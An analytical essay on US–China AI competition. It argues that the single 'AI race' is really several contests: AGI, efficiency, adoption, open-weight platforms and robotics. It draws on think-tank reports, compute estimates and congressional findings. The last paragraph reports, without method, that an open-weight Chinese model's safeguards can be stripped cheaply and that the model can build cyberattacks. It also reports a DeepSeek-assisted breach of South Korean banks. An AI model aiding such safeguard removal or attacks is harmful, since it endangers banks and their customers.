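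In the White House's AI plan, the prize is broad economic and military benefits and the power to set global standards, rather than AGI. These will go to whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem", according to the plan's opening lines, which Asia Times reproduces. The White House wants America to have the most powerful AI systems, and also wants other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. A country could easily succeed at one of these and fail at the other, so the plan's single "race" is at least two contests.

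### How the story spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones overtake them.

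Officials took up the idea too. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Two years later a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite as a call to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples of race language from both parties at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

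The Biden and Trump administrations used the same AI race to justify nearly opposite chip policies, and they didn't necessarily mean the same thing by winning it. Several of Biden's officials thought AGI might come soon and give its owner lasting dominance, so they tried to keep chips away from China. Trump's advisers disagree among themselves about AGI, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea that it is imminent a distraction. His colleague David Sacks said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips.

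The arms-race story has been useful to companies. Opponents of a 2024 California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the action plan. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms". The companies' interest is a reason to check the story, but they could benefit from it even if it were true. Critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's policy. The actions of Chinese companies and officials are better evidence of whether the story is true.

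### Efficiency, adoption and physical machines

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese companies are mostly running a different race from American ones. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026), he contrasts them with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year in the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese companies also build advanced models, but he finds that they compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

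Chan points to designs that use each chip more efficiently. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, so a model with 100 billion of them needs about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 50 at 4 bits. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power. Some of that performance may come from *distillation*, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale with its models. Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because the laboratories have published real innovations.

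His evidence on adoption comes from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained numbers so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. As examples of physical integration, he describes phones that can order food by operating other apps, robotaxi services in several countries and companies preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots.

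Chan gives two reasons for this pattern. American export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, and the Chinese government steers them towards practical uses through its "AI Plus" programme.

Aiming at adoption doesn't mean that China is ahead in it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three surveys that disagree:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
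|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China's lead is much clearer in factories, where it had about 2 million robots in 2024, against fewer than 400,000 in the United States.

### Four kinds of competition

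Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, distinguishes four types of competition in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society.

| Type | What would count as winning | Who can win | How Graylin applies it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple race | Reaching a set benchmark first | One competitor | Benchmark leads change monthly and don't last |
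| Arms race | Having a capability and denying it to the rival | One side, at the other's expense | The technology spreads too fast to contain |
| Innovation race | Repeatedly producing things people want | Many | Robotics, AI agents, clean energy |
| Platform race | Getting others to keep building on your system | Several, with no final result | Open models, cloud services |

He thinks the United States is putting most of its effort into the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. He expects the Chinese approach to bring more lasting value.

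This depends on AGI not giving its first owner a decisive advantage. Graylin argues that rivals would copy the AGI, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. But in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the main steps from automated research to superintelligence take months, so a four-year lead would be more than enough to get there before rivals caught up.

Graylin's use of the stag hunt has a similar problem. In Grace's version, both players do best by refusing to build a dangerous AI. Graylin instead makes superintelligence the stag, and says the United States is foolishly hunting it alone while China catches hares, meaning useful everyday products. A lone hunter can't catch a stag, but nobody has shown that one country can't build superintelligence. If one can, the United States has made a risky bet that it may still win. The analogy works better if the stag is a *safe*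 superintelligence, since rivals who don't cooperate may have too little time to make one.

### A race mainly between American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the US–China race for dominance through AGI began largely as a fiction and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-linked actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of China racing to superintelligence.

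China's public plans fit his account fairly well. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors reports that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. A secret project wouldn't appear in public plans, but it would still need that computing power.

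In Brookings' June 2026 discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but don't organise their plans around AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that the idea of a single race is too simple. But he thought competition with the other country was more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy, where it is often used to justify decisions already made.

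Edelman also said that American laboratories chase the prize while the Chinese government and its laboratories chase the application. This compares companies with a government. Comparing governments with governments and companies with companies makes the two countries look more similar. The American action plan devotes a section to getting other countries to adopt American technology, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective.

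These Chinese companies have much less money to spend than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about where the race is mostly taking place more convincing than the claim that Chinese companies aren't in it. DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning models in four months, so a smaller budget doesn't rule a competitor out.

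### Seven per cent

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated for Epoch AI that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

Researchers used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its buildings can use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 working chips, with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger.

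The gap between China and the United States is mostly in chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, so China has over 40% as much. But in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

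One reading is that China is in the same race and losing. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei was keeping its chips at home because it couldn't make enough of them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse as models advance. A country that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware would have small data centres and very efficient models.

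A country or company that wants AI in phones and factories has less need for one gigantic training site. The Chinese government also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States relaxed its controls on them, because it wanted to protect its own chip industry.

Judging by Cottier and Bye's figures, the gap between the two countries' largest sites seems to exist both because China has few chips and because it spreads them out. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or around 60% of Colossus 2. If China had put them all in one place, the gap would have been far smaller, but that site would still have been smaller than Colossus 2, a single American site.

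Even China's refusal of the H200s is ambiguous. It makes little sense if Chinese leaders expect the race to end in 2027, but good sense if they expect it to end much later and don't want to depend on their rival. The share of scarce chips that Chinese companies use to train ever larger models, instead of serving customers, would be better evidence of their aims than the size of any data centre.

Building robots is ambiguous too. Transformer notes that several leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body that can interact with the world, so for them building robots is another route to AGI.

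### Chinese models inside American companies

The spread of Chinese models in the United States is better evidence of a separate platform race. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

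IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that one of them could take six months to replace. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

It isn't obvious what Alibaba gains if Airbnb uses its models without paying. The committees think the Chinese state wants other countries to depend on its technology, and they quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Graylin thinks the open releases came from ordinary commercial competition, with Alibaba trying to sell cloud services and DeepSeek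 trying to attract researchers. Both explanations could be true, since a government can encourage something that companies started for their own reasons.

The same Airbnb assistant also counts as a success for both countries, because it adds to Qwen's users and to the number of American businesses using AI. This is why CSIS warns against simple comparisons of adoption.

The committees describe a single race, with America "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen intelligence to catch up. But one of their main findings is that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses want. An American company could build superintelligence without solving that problem.

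### Contests that feed each other

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The strongest argument against treating them as separate is that they share chips, people and models. A chip that runs a shopping assistant can later help train a more powerful model. Graylin says that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, and many researchers can move between countries or from consumer products to AGI.

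American and Chinese developers build on each other's models. The American coding company Cursor adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Chinese companies had relied on those outputs, smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad. In November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six.

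Several races could also turn into one. If AGI arrived and could design better robots, cheaper models and new weapons, the company or country that owned it might win the other contests as well. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI could reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. So his claim about how the race story began doesn't settle what would happen later.

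Belief in the race may already be changing what China does. Export controls have given it a strong reason to make all its own chips, and doing so would leave the United States with less influence over China later. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction looks more like an arms race than a platform race. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told an American researcher that the action plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

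This makes the fiction hard to test after the fact. If China pools its chips for a national AGI project in 2027, people who believed in the race will say they were right, and doubters will say the believers caused it. China's actions before 2027 are therefore better evidence about who was right, and so far they don't look much like a national push to build AGI.

### Different dates, effects and plans

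If there are several races, the date when a machine first surpasses people may not be the one that matters most to a particular country. Suppose an American company builds AI that can run a factory in 2028, but American factories take ten years to adopt it. A Chinese company matches it in 2029, and Chinese factories take five years. China's factories would then be running on AI by 2034, four years before America's, even though the Chinese company built the technology a year later.

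Militaries have the same delay. Graylin notes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that the military planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

AI can also turn out better for some countries than for others. If AGI comes much later than American investors expect, the United States has more to lose than China, because so much of its recent growth depends on building data centres. CSIS reports that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. China's smaller investments in factories could still pay off. If AGI comes soon and its owner keeps control of it, China could easily be the one with more to lose.

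Which race the superpowers think they are in also affects other countries. As AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains, a government that fears a war fought with AI will want to keep its best systems away from third countries, which might leak them. Sacks's idea of winning would make the same countries valuable customers. A country such as Brazil or Kenya could therefore gain or lose access to the best AI depending on how Washington defines winning.

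One national plan can't easily prepare for all this, because a measure that helps in one contest can hurt in another. To compete with Qwen, the United States would have to publish good open-weight models, as the House committees recommend, but Chinese laboratories could download them too. Keeping the best models secret protects a lead in an arms race but also gives Airbnb another reason to use Qwen.

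Some preparation becomes easier if the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. The US Congress could slow most of it without China's agreement. If Parekh's estimate of a nine-month lead is right, the American companies could all pause for six months and still be ahead, even if their Chinese rivals carried on at full speed. Those rivals might slow down too, since they have partly been learning from American models. A much longer pause would still need China's cooperation.

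Congress can't recall models that people have already downloaded. In September 2026, according to the House committees, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Within weeks, an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model had broken into several of South Korea's largest banks. Those banks needed better defences even though South Korea isn't one of the two countries in the supposed race.
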